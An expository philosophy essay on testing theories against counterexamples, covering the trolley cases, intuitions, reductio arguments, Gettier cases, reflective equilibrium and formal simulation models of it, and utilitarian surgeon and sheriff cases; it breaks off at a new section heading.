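# How to Weigh a Theory's Counterintuitive Implications: Reflective Equilibrium, Reductio Arguments and the Comparison of Rival Theories

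## What it is to test a theory against cases

Philosophers test a theory, meaning a set of general principles, by working out its verdicts about particular cases, real or imaginary. These verdicts might concern which acts are right, which beliefs amount to knowledge, or which gamble a rational person would take. Philosophers have abandoned many theories solely because some of their verdicts seemed plainly wrong. Occasionally they have kept the theory and concluded that the verdict was correct. Such arguments are common in ethics, epistemology (the study of knowledge) and decision theory (the study of rational choice), and philosophers in all three fields disagree about how much it should count against a theory that a verdict seems wrong.

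### One theory and two trolleys

The best-known example tests classical utilitarianism against two cases about a runaway trolley. Classical utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative yields a greater sum of well-being minus suffering. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, states the traditional view in the same if-and-only-if form. On this view, every act that reaches the highest available sum is right and every other act is wrong, whatever the circumstances. A single case in which the act with the highest sum is wrong would therefore make the theory false.

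Thomson (1985) described both cases in *The Trolley Problem*. In the switch case, the brakes of a trolley have failed, its driver has fainted, and it is running towards five workmen who cannot get off the track. A passer-by can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the passer-by is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which would kill him and save the five. Lillehammer, in a later volume of essays also called *The Trolley Problem*, traces the puzzle to a 1967 article on abortion by Philippa Foot. Foot compared a tram driver who steers towards one man and away from five with a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages.

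Suppose that each of the six people would enjoy the same further amount of well-being, *w*, if he survived, and that nothing else of value is at stake. Throwing the switch preserves 5*w*, as does pushing the man, while doing nothing in either case preserves *w*. According to classical utilitarianism, only these sums matter, so the passer-by ought to sacrifice the one person in both cases.

Most people judge the two cases differently. Thomson thought that the passer-by may throw the switch, and reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the man would be impermissible. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the answers of 1,785 philosophers who completed a questionnaire in 2020. On the switch case, 63 percent accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley and 13 percent towards leaving it. On the footbridge case, 22 percent favoured pushing the man, 56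 percent opposed it, and the rest gave other answers. At least four in ten therefore endorsed diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. The switch case is useful to critics of utilitarianism because it shows that people who object to the push are not simply refusing to trade one life for five.

### Intuitions and counterexamples

In the footbridge case, the theory conflicts with an intuition. Someone has an intuition when a principle, or a claim about a case, seems true or false to them without their having inferred it from anything else. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, takes this notion from the philosopher George Bealer and stresses that what seems true to someone can differ from what they believe. Bealer's example is Axiom V, a principle about collections on which Gottlob Frege tried to found arithmetic. Bertrand Russell showed that it is false by deriving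 a contradiction from it, yet it still seems true to people who know this. People can also believe something that doesn't seem true to them. Anyone can work out with pencil and paper that 643 times 721 is 463,603, but to most people this does not *seem* true or false at all.

A utilitarian can therefore admit that pushing the man seems wrong and still believe it is right. The survey figures record what philosophers believe rather than how the case seems to them, so some of the 22 percent who would push the man may find it as repugnant as everyone else does.

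A counterexample is a possible case in which a theory's verdict conflicts with a widely shared intuition. This definition, which follows Weatherson's, is weaker than the one mathematicians use. The number 2 conclusively refutes the claim that all primes are odd, because anyone can check that 2 is both prime and even. We have no comparable way to check that pushing the man is wrong. In the weaker sense, a theory can have a counterexample and still be true, if the intuition is mistaken.

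Clashes with intuition are hard to avoid for any theory worth having. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), intuitions about cases serve as a test of moral theories, but they also conflict with one another, and part of the point of a theory is to resolve those conflicts in a principled way. A list of everything that seems right would never clash with intuition, but, as Weatherson remarks, it would not be a theory.

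### Contradiction and absurdity

People often call the footbridge argument against utilitarianism a reductio ad absurdum, but that phrase covers arguments of very different strength. Nicholas Rescher, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, sorts them by whether the claim under attack implies a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or only something implausible.

A strict reductio refutes a claim by deriving a contradiction from it. Rescher's example starts with a number *x* that is not zero and supposes that *x* divided by 0 is some definite quantity *Q*. Then *x* equals 0 times *Q*. But 0 times anything is 0, so *x* both is and is not zero. Nobody can accept that conclusion, so at least one premise must be rejected. Logic alone does not determine which one, since the derivation also relied on the rule that 0 times anything is 0. Mathematicians reject the supposition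 about *Q* because the rest of arithmetic depends on the rule.

An argument to absurdity attacks a claim by deriving from it something that is consistent but seems unacceptable. The footbridge argument belongs here. "It is right to push the man" is a horrible thing to assert, but it contains no contradiction. Three claims are in play:

1. Classical utilitarianism is true.
2. If classical utilitarianism is true, it is right to push the man.
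3. It is not right to push the man.

Any two of these three claims entail that the remaining one is false. Suppose that both sides accept claim 2. The critic starts from claim 3, that pushing is not right, and infers that utilitarianism is false. The utilitarian starts from claim 1, that utilitarianism is true, and infers that pushing is right. Both inferences are valid and use the same conditional, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. The choice between them depends on whether claim 1 or claim 3 has better support, which the argument itself does not establish.

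Thomson's article shows how much a test can depend on the initial verdict about a case. Foot's work suggests the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which would explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to supply organs to five dying ones. Thomson tested the principle on the switch case. A passer-by who throws the switch kills one, and a passer-by who does nothing lets five die, so the principle implies that he may not throw it. Thomson thought that he may, so she rejected the principle. Lillehammer notes that years later she changed her mind and denied that the passer-by may throw the switch. Her 1985 argument is still valid, but without her original verdict it lacks a premise, and the principle may be true after all.

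In the same article, Thomson resolved a clash by questioning the link between principle and verdict, which claim 2 supplies in the footbridge argument. The principle here is that killing five is worse than killing one. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them. If he does not operate, he will have killed five people, and if he does, he will have killed only the healthy one. The principle appears to favour operating, yet operating still seems plainly wrong. One could reject the principle, but Thomson preferred to keep it and deny that it has this implication. She argued that a ranking of acts from bad to worse does not by itself settle what a person may do.

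### How customs differ between subfields

Philosophers treat counterexamples differently in different fields, and the contrast is sharpest between ethics and the theory of knowledge. On a traditional analysis, a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier 1963) offered two cases against this analysis. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without knowing it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but it seems clear that he does not know it, since he is right only by luck.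 Cases of justified true belief that seem not to be knowledge are now called Gettier cases.

Epistemologists widely took such cases to refute the analysis at once. Weatherson describes this as normal practice in their field, where dozens of later accounts of knowledge were each rejected because of a single counterexample, and he finds much the same practice in work on causation. In ethics, he says, hardly anyone regards the cases against utilitarianism as immediately fatal, although the intuitions behind them are very common. Either some difference between the cases justifies the difference in treatment, or one group of philosophers is making a mistake. Weatherson thinks the mistake is usually the epistemologists'. He considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the traditional analysis is good enough to justify rejecting the intuition about Smith.

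An epistemologist might defend the custom of giving intuition more authority in epistemology than in ethics by arguing that an analysis of knowledge is meant to capture a concept people already have. Their verdicts about who knows what are then close to being its subject matter, whereas a moral theory may set out to correct the verdicts it contradicts. Weatherson's discussion suggests an answer. People who counted whales as fish were applying a concept they already had, but they were wrong about which likeness among fish mattered most. They could have discovered this by learning more about other fish, without learning anything new about whales. Competent users of a word can evidently misapply it systematically. This does not rescue the traditional analysis of knowledge, but it means the greater authority of intuition in epistemology needs an argument and cannot rest on custom.

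The PhilPapers figures suggest that philosophers follow the custom less strictly than its reputation implies. Of the 1,025 who answered the question about knowledge, 24 percent still accepted or leaned towards the justified true belief analysis, against 32 percent for some other analysis and 31 percent for the view that knowledge has no analysis. Some of that 24 percent may still agree that Smith lacks knowledge. Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to anything the person correctly deduces from it. Anyone who rejects either assumption can say that Smith was never justified in his conclusion, so the traditional analysis does not imply that he knows.

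In ethics, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, on which the rightness of an act depends on the value of outcomes. Since 22 percent would push the man off the bridge, at least one respondent in twelve favours consequentialism without endorsing the push. Some of them may hold a version that counts the killing itself as a bad outcome, in addition to the death, and others may doubt that pushing would have the best outcome.

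### Four replies to a counterexample

A critic who is convinced by a counterexample can discard the theory or amend it until it no longer implies the unwelcome verdict. *Objections to Utilitarianism* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023) lists four responses open to utilitarians, which defenders of any other theory can also use: deny that the theory implies the verdict, explain the intuition away, show that the rival theories do no better, or accept the implication.

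Denying the implication means rejecting claim 2. A person on a real footbridge could not be sure that one body would stop a trolley. Chappell and colleagues argue that utilitarians who know how easily people misjudge such things will follow the ordinary rules against killing in all but exceptional circumstances. They add that utilitarians may need a different reply if a critic resorts to an outlandish hypothetical that stipulates away all such doubts.

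A defender can instead grant claim 2 and undermine the support for claim 3 by explaining why people would think the push wrong whether or not it was. Perhaps they focus on the man on the bridge and think of the five on the track only as a number. If an explanation like this is correct, the intuition is weak evidence against the theory, though the push might still be wrong.

Comparing utilitarianism with its rivals changes none of the three claims. Suppose a rival forbids the push in the footbridge case because it forbids every killing of an innocent person, however many lives depend on it. It then also forbids killing one to save a million, which many people find at least as hard to believe as utilitarianism's approval of the push. For them, the footbridge case would be no overall reason to give up utilitarianism for that theory. Both theories might still be false, and a rival that avoided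 both objections would be better than either.

Accepting the implication, which philosophers often call biting the bullet, means keeping the theory and giving up claim 3. The defender says that pushing the man is right, although it seems wrong. They concede that this counts against the theory, but argue that the case for the theory outweighs it or that other theories have worse problems elsewhere. The defender concedes less if they have already explained the intuition away, so the two replies often appear together.

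Any weighing of a theory's counterintuitive implications depends on reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. The following sections explain this process first and then discuss each reply in turn.

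## Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

In the footbridge argument, the critic keeps the judgment that pushing the man is wrong, and the utilitarian keeps the theory. Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding which of the two to give up. Someone who uses it treats both judgments and principles as open to revision and adjusts them to each other until they agree. The resulting state of agreement is also called reflective equilibrium. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers use it even more often than they endorse it.

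In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect judgments about the topic, both particular and general.
2. Set aside any that people made in conditions where mistakes are likely.
3. Look for principles that would account for the remaining judgments.
4. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever has less support.
5. Apply the revised principles to new cases, and repeat until no further change is an improvement.

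Philosophers consider counterexamples at step 4. That step gives priority to neither cases nor principles, so a philosopher can respond to a counterexample by giving up either the theory or the intuition.

### From logic to ethics

Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 to explain how rules of inference are justified. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022), a handbook chapter with the same title as Knight's entry, traces the method from there. On Goodman's account, we amend a rule when it licenses an inference that we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference when it breaks a rule that we refuse to amend. For example, a gambler who has seen five reds in a row may infer that black is due. This breaks the rule that earlier spins have no effect on the next one, and most people who understand the rule give up the inference. But the rule that whatever has always happened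 will happen again would let a man who has woken up every morning so far infer that he will never die, and here people give up the rule. Goodman admitted that it is circular to justify rules by inferences and inferences by rules. He thought the circle harmless because agreement between the two was the only justification that either needed.

John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He proposed to find principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. If the answer conflicts with a firm conviction, such as the belief that racial discrimination is unjust, one can revise the conditions of the agreement or give up the conviction. Rawls called such convictions "provisional fixed points" because a theory ought to match them, but they remain open to revision.

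In a 1974 paper, Rawls added that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from "it is wrong to push the man" to "everyone's well-being matters equally". Principles differ from judgments in their role, since they are proposed as ways to systematize what a person already accepts. A utilitarian facing the footbridge argument can therefore also start from judgments, and may find it as hard to deny that everyone's well-being matters equally as the critic finds it to approve of the push.

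Rawls also suggested in 1974 that the inquiry could set aside moral truth and investigate which moral conceptions people hold, or would hold after reflection. The footbridge case might then show that utilitarianism misdescribes most people's morality, but the theory could still be true. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report that most later writers have ignored this suggestion and treat the method as a way to justify moral beliefs. An argument against a theory's truth depends on this more ambitious reading.

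### Which judgments to admit

Rawls counted only considered judgments, and he had described a similar filter as early as 1951. In Knight's summary, a person making such a judgment must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get the answer right. They need adequate information, they must not be frightened or upset, and they must not stand to gain or lose from the answer. A passer-by whose brother is working on the side track would fail the last condition. Readers of Thomson's article easily meet all of them, since she stipulates the facts and they have nothing at stake. A utilitarian therefore cannot use the filter to dismiss their judgments about the footbridge case.

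Rawls also set aside judgments that people make with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity, their hesitant judgments are part of it too. Knight imagines a person with far-right commitments who feels some faint appeal in equality and liberty. Rawls's filter would remove these faint judgments, which might have led this person to better principles. David Lewis would use no filter, because he thought intuitions and philosophical theories are both just opinions, and the task is to bring them into equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter.

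Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have pushed instead for a stricter rule that would admit only beliefs that already have some justification. Defenders of the method mostly reject this rule, because one of the things they hope to find out is what counts as a justified moral belief, and the rule would settle that before anyone had looked at the arguments.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A narrow equilibrium matches principles to the judgments a person began with, allowing only minor changes to those judgments. To reach a wide equilibrium, a person would ideally consider every principle their judgments might plausibly conform to, along with all the arguments for and against each. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

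The wide version therefore already requires comparing rival theories. A philosopher who gives up utilitarianism because of the footbridge case, without asking how any other theory fares, has at best reached a narrow equilibrium, and almost nobody argues that this is enough for justification.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate what the comparison can change with the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should tax people to provide a good life for everyone, that nobody's chances should depend on their parents, that the state should not interfere with harmless economic choices, and that nobody should be poor when there is enough for all. She also believes that the American economic system is unjust, but she sets this judgment aside because she suspects herself of envy and ignorance.

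She considers two principles. The first is utilitarian and divides resources to maximize total well-being. It fits her views on taxes, parents and poverty, as well as her belief that nobody is really responsible for what they do. She could adopt it by giving up only her judgments about desert and non-interference, and her beliefs would then be coherent. If she had considered no other principle, she could have stopped there. But the second principle, which is closer to Rawls's own, preserves more of what she believes about justice. It requires fair access to social advantages and rules that most benefit the worst off. It conflicts with her denial of responsibility, but she trusts her moral beliefs more than her metaphysics, so she adopts it. She then makes some small repairs, such as saying that hard workers are *entitled* to a reward rather than that they deserve one.

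Oona's views on responsibility are an example of what Norman Daniels, in an influential 1979 article, called background theories. Such theories can support a principle independently of how well it matches judgments about cases. Rawls assumed that persons are separate in a way that prevents a benefit to one from making up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were less important, and his view makes it easier to accept the trade-offs that utilitarianism recommends. Someone convinced by Parfit has a reason to favour utilitarianism that doesn't depend on judgments about trolley cases.

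Daniels required this support to be independent, a condition now known as the independence constraint. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts the principle that justice guarantees everyone a decent minimum. They then defend the principle by claiming that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. These claims support the principle, but if the person denies responsibility only because they are convinced that nobody should be very badly off, they have counted one conviction twice. Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because a person who invented background beliefs to suit their moral judgments would not be following the method anyway. Daniels was also concerned that a principle can match every case considered so far by accident. Support from an unrelated theory makes this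 less likely. DePaul replies that testing the principle on enough further cases would serve the same purpose.

Versions of the method also differ in how far they let people move from their initial judgments and in whose judgments they use. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgments a weak presumption in their favour, while DePaul allows that a person might end up converted to the views of Marx or Nietzsche. François Schroeter would let people clarify and correct their judgments without aiming at any system of principles. In 1971, Rawls counted only his own views and the reader's. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit revised their theory of disadvantage after interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. Alice Baderin recommends using the public's verdicts about cases but not its theories. She argues that philosophers' own verdicts are seldom independent of the principles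 they are supposed to test.

### Thomson's change of mind

Thomson's reversal about the switch is an example of revising a judgment about a case to fit a principle. In 1985, she rejected the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she accepted the principle and gave up her verdict that the bystander may throw the switch. *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (Rechnitzer 2022) reconstructs her reasoning as a series of adjustments.

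Thomson begins with four verdicts. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from a mob, and nobody may push the heavy man off the footbridge. The driver of a runaway trolley must steer it away from five people and towards one, and a bystander at a switch may also divert it towards the one. She adds a 
second principle to the principle that one must let five people die rather than kill one. It says that one must not kill five if one can instead kill one, which explains the driver's duty, because a driver who runs down five people kills them. The first principle explains the verdicts about the judge and the footbridge. But a bystander who leaves the switch alone also merely lets five people die, so the first principle forbids him to turn the trolley, contrary to the fourth verdict.

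Rechnitzer argues that Thomson could not yet simply drop her verdict about the bystander. She found it compelling and believed most people agreed. Nothing so far showed that the bystander was more like the person on the footbridge than like the driver. She could instead have rejected the principle, as she did in 1985, but that would have left three of the four verdicts without support, and by 2008 she no longer found any existing solution satisfactory. So she looked for more judgments.

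Suppose the bystander can also turn the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. Thomson judged that he may not kill the workman when he could save the five by dying himself. That would be like stealing money to donate to the charity Oxfam instead of giving one's own. She also judged that he need not sacrifice himself, since morality does not demand altruism on that scale. He may therefore let the five die.

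Thomson then considered the case without the third option. If the bystander would have refused to die for the five, she argued, he cannot decently make the workman die for them. If he would have been willing, he still cannot expect the workman to be equally generous, because the workman has no duty to give up his life and has not agreed to do so. Either way, the bystander may not throw the switch. Thomson's original verdict now conflicted with several of her other judgments as well as with the principle, and she abandoned it.

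Rechnitzer adds a step that Thomson did not take, which reduces the nine principles accumulated so far to three. The position then depends mainly on one principle, that duties not to harm people outweigh duties to help them. Rechnitzer considers the reversal defensible, because a whole group of judgments outweighed the old verdict, but concludes that Thomson had not reached reflective equilibrium. Thomson relied on a contested distinction between killing and letting die, drew no support from background theories, and did not compare her position with any developed alternative.

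Her critics deny that the new judgments support her conclusion. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, imagines a bystander who could save five people by blackening someone's toenail. If he would not accept a black toenail himself, he cannot decently feel entitled to inflict one on somebody else. Yet he ought to inflict it, because five people will otherwise die. What someone can decently feel entitled to do is therefore a poor guide to what they may do. Thomson might answer that the bystander has a duty to give up his own toenail but, in the trolley case, no duty to give up his life. But this answer needs a new principle, that one may impose a harm on others only if one would have been required to bear it oneself. Shaver thinks people are more confident of the verdict that the bystander may throw the switch than of any such principle, and anyone who agrees with him should have kept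 that verdict.

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, raises similar doubts. She thinks one may put a shield around the five even if it will deflect the trolley towards someone else, and even if one would not have done so had the trolley been deflected towards oneself. She also attacks the principle that one must not kill five if one can instead kill one. Suppose the driver can avoid running down the five only by pressing a button that topples the heavy man into the trolley's path. The principle requires him to press it, which seems to Kamm as wrong as cutting up a healthy patient for organs. Thomson meant the principle to hold only when other things are equal, but a defender who relies on this proviso has to say what is unequal here. Thomson's article does not consider the case, and her principles and verdicts agreed with each other partly because she had not yet tested them against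 it.

### A formal model

Richard Foley complained that the method leaves people to "muck about", resolving conflicts however they think best. Beisbart, Betz and Brun answered such complaints in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) with a model precise enough to run on a computer. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, some of which imply others. An agent has a set of commitments *C* (the sentences they accept) and a theory *T* (a consistent set of principles from the same list). The theory's content is everything that follows from its principles.

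Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* is high when the commitments match the theory's content. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* is high when the agent has given up few of their initial commitments, *C*₀. The overall value is a weighted sum, and in the main example the weights are

*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

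Let *N* be the number of sentences in the topic, not counting negations separately. The formulas are then

account = 1 − (*a*/*N*)²

systematicity = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*q*)²

faithfulness = 1 − (*f*/*N*)²

Here *a* is the sum of penalties of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which the agent has no view. The theory has *p* principles and *q* sentences in its content. A theory with no principles gets a systematicity of zero. The number of initial commitments that the agent now denies or no longer holds is *f*. New commitments do not reduce faithfulness. Because of the squares, one more mismatch lowers the score only slightly when the fit is good and much more when it is already bad.

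The agent starts by choosing the theory that gives the highest *Z* for their current commitments. They then choose the commitments that give the highest *Z* for that theory, and keep alternating until neither step changes anything. The process must end because there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, and every change raises *Z*, since the agent keeps their current position in a tie.

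The example has seven sentences. Sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆. Sentence s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. Sentences s₁ and s₂ cannot both be true, because s₁ implies s₄ and s₂ implies its negation.

In case B, the agent begins with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, which are inconsistent because s₂ rules out s₄. The best theory for them has s₁ as its only principle, which gives a *Z* of 0.982. The agent then accepts everything that follows from s₁, including the negation of s₂, and *Z* rises to 0.998. *Z* would have been lower if the agent had kept s₂ as an exception to the theory (0.993), or had built a theory on s₂ instead and given up s₃ and s₄ (0.992). So the agent gives up s₂, the commitment hardest to fit into a system with the others.

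This result depends on the weights. Once the agent has adopted s₁, denying s₂ reduces faithfulness, and keeping it reduces account by the same amount. Denying it is therefore better exactly when account has more weight than faithfulness. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how heavily one weights faithfulness.

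In case C, the agent begins with s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆ and s₇, which are consistent but which no single principle covers. The process then runs as follows:

| Step | Theory | Commitments | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s₂, s₃ | s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.970 |
| 2. Adjust commitments | s₂, s₃ | not-s₁, s₂, s₃, not-s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.987 |
| 3. Simplify the theory | s₂ | not-s₁, s₂, s₃, not-s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.991 |
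| 4. Adjust commitments | s₂ | not-s₁, s₂, not-s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | 0.992 |

At step 1, leaving s₃ out of the theory would have reduced account too much, because the fit was still poor. By step 3, the fit is perfect, so the agent can accept one mismatch to get a simpler theory. At step 4, the agent stops believing s₃, although they began with it and nothing they believe contradicts it.

The theory chosen at step 1 was tied with another, consisting of s₁ and s₇. An agent who happens to pick that one ends up with s₁ as the only principle and the same *Z* of 0.992. Two people could therefore start with the same commitments, weigh everything alike and make no mistakes, yet one could end up accepting s₄ and the other denying it. If s₄ were the judgment that pushing the heavy man is wrong, whether a person accepted or denied it would depend on chance.

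Beisbart and colleagues then ran two larger tests to see how often the process finds the best available combination, or global optimum. In the first, they kept the weights fixed and drew 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95 percent of the end points were global optima. In the second, they reused the initial commitments from their four illustrative cases and varied the weights at random 500 times, and 88 percent of the end points were global optima. The process can miss a global optimum because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments, so an agent may get stuck where improvement would require changing both at once. An optimum can also leave some mismatch between commitments and theory, and agents reached one with no mismatch in about 71 percent of runs in the first test and 57 percent in the second.

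These tests show that the method is coherent and that its steps usually lead where they should, as measured by *Z*, but not that *Z* measures the right thing. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights belong to the method, vary with the topic, or are up to each person. They suggest, among other things, looking for weights that produce the results defenders of the method expect. A philosopher could hardly use weights chosen that way to prove to an opponent that a counterexample is decisive, since the opponent could choose others.

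### Whether people who start apart converge

Critics have long objected that people who begin with different judgments will end in different equilibria. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested this with the same model, weighting account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. The simulations covered 13,000 randomly generated seven-sentence topics, each with two random sets of initial commitments. Freivogel counted only end points that were global optima with no mismatch between commitments and theory.

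Among the starting points that led to at least one such equilibrium, 77 percent led to exactly one. When two agents each had a single possible equilibrium, it was the same one in only 27 percent of pairs. The share of pairs whose commitments could all be true together rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end, although about a sixth of the pairs that started out compatible finished incompatible.

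In another test, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments in each. A typical topic had only 22 different equilibria, which counts against the charge that the method can justify any position. But in every topic, each of the seven sentences belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another, so someone who started from different commitments could end up rejecting any given judgment.

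Freivogel suspects that the demand for systematicity produces most of the agreement. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used, which favour systematicity more strongly, 57 percent of final pairs were compatible, compared with 23 percent when systematicity had a weight of only 0.10. If this is right, the agents agree because few simple theories are available to them, and their agreement is little evidence that they have found the truth. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

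Rawls accepted that there might be more than one equilibrium, even for a single person. T. M. Scanlon denies that this makes justification relative to each person. When someone else has reached a different equilibrium, he recommends asking whether the two people diverged in their initial judgments, in a later revision, or in the principles they considered. If one of them made a worse decision at that point, that person's position is less justified, even though it is in equilibrium. If neither is at fault, Scanlon concludes that both positions are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism and not relativism. Freivogel's agents could not make this comparison because they never learned of one another's conclusions, so real philosophers might do better than the simulations suggest. The comparison would not help in case C, however, because the agents diverge at a tie, where neither did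 anything wrong.

### Bad starting points

Brandt's main objection, in 1979, was that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs a person holds more strongly are more credible. If they aren't, making the beliefs consistent may produce only a coherent fiction. Kelly and McGrath sharpened the objection by imagining a person who judges, calmly and with full information, that killing at random is morally required, a judgment that passes Rawls's filter.

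The formal model has the same limitation. Its seven sentences have no content, so the values of *Z* would not change if s₁ were a demand for random killing. Scanlon answers that justification comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgments and often modify them. Knight compares the random killer with a scientist whose unshakeable creationism makes their findings unreasonable, even though they apparently followed scientific procedure. The comparison is imperfect because observations can surprise the creationist whatever they believe, while the killer only has to answer arguments that appeal to their own other judgments. If those judgments are equally perverse, the process may not correct them.

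A better repair is to require more than coherence. In Rechnitzer's version of the method, at least some of the final commitments must be credible independently of their fit with the rest, for example because they rest on observation, testimony or intuition. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe a related view on which full justification needs both coherence and some justification from another source. This concedes part of Brandt's point, but anyone who argues from counterexamples should accept that. The footbridge case can count against utilitarianism only if the judgment about it has some credibility before anyone builds a theory around it.

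### Whether the method is empty

The wide version allows so much that Peter Singer called it "close to vacuous". Singer had argued that the footbridge intuition is a product of evolution and deserves no weight. A defender of reflective equilibrium could accept this argument as a background theory and discard the intuition, or reject the argument and keep the intuition, and in either case say that the method worked. Raz concluded that reflective equilibrium is not a method in moral philosophy, because people who use it still have to go through the usual arguments about which methods and theories are best.

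Scanlon admits that the charge is largely correct, but replies that the method still forbids declaring any class of judgments or principles justified in advance, or excluding any class of considered judgments from the start. In the footbridge dispute, this rules out a critic who treats verdicts about cases as data that no theory could overturn, and a utilitarian who refuses to consider such verdicts at all. A utilitarian who has considered the verdict and given a reason to discount it is still following the method, as is a critic who has considered the theory's merits and found them insufficient.

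## Checking that the theory has the implication

A utilitarian and a critic need to weigh a verdict that seems wrong only if utilitarianism really implies it. To check this, it helps to write the argument as numbered steps: the theory, the facts of the case, the verdict that follows from them, and the judgment that this verdict is mistaken.

### Two arguments written out

The surgeon in Thomson's 1985 article is so skilled that every organ he transplants takes. Two of his patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart, and all five will die unless they get them today. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. The argument against classical utilitarianism then runs:

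1. An act is right if and only if no alternative yields a greater sum of well-being minus suffering.
2. The surgeon can kill the visitor and save the five patients, or leave him alone and let them die. He has no other option, nobody will ever find out, and nothing else of value depends on the choice.
3. So it is right to kill the visitor (from 1 and 2).
4. It is not right to kill the visitor.
5. So premise 1 is false.

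The sheriff comes from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, argued that utilitarianism, applied consistently, requires unjust punishments. His example gives an argument of the same form:

1. Classical utilitarianism is true.
2. The sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and executing him. Nobody will discover the fraud, and the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will.
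3. So it is right to frame and execute the man (from 1 and 2).
4. It is not right to frame and execute him.
5. So premise 1 is false.

The facts in premise 2 need not be true of any actual surgeon or sheriff, because premise 1 covers every possible act. But the verdict must follow from those facts, and readers must have them in mind when they reject it.

### Missing consequences and missing options

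Suppose again that each survivor would enjoy further well-being *w*. Killing the visitor preserves 5*w* and sparing him preserves *w*, so the killing is right only if it does no more than 4*w* of harm in other ways. If the news got out and a thousand people later died because they avoided hospitals, the loss would be 1,000*w*. A risk of discovery above 0.4 percent would then make the killing worse in expectation than sparing him. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow if premise 2 leaves out secrecy.

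J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, made the same point about the sheriff. He thought that in actual cases the fraud might be discovered, and the loss of respect for law could be even worse than hundreds of painful deaths. But Smart saw that McCloskey could always strengthen the story, for example by giving the sheriff first-rate evidence that he will not be caught. Premise 1 ranks acts by their actual results, so a reckless sheriff who happens to be lucky acts rightly by that standard. Other utilitarians rank acts by the results the agent has reason to expect. With the added evidence, McCloskey's sheriff acts rightly on either version, because his act has the best results and he has reason to expect them.

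Critics can also overlook an option. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, proposes that the five patients draw lots and that the loser's healthy organs go to the other four. The loser would have died anyway, the lottery violates nobody's rights, and as many people survive as if the surgeon had killed the visitor. This works if each patient needs a different organ. In Thomson's version, a kidney patient who lost could not supply the other kidney patient, but the heart patient could supply all four others. If he volunteered, four patients and the visitor would live, which also preserves 5*w*. Killing the visitor would take one more operation, and according to premise 1, even that small disadvantage would make it wrong.

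The critic can rule this out by stipulating that the five patients' organs do not match one another. A critic is free to describe any possible case, although the post calls such additions ad hoc. The problem with them is that each one makes readers judge a stranger case than the one they started with.

### What makes an act right and how to decide what to do

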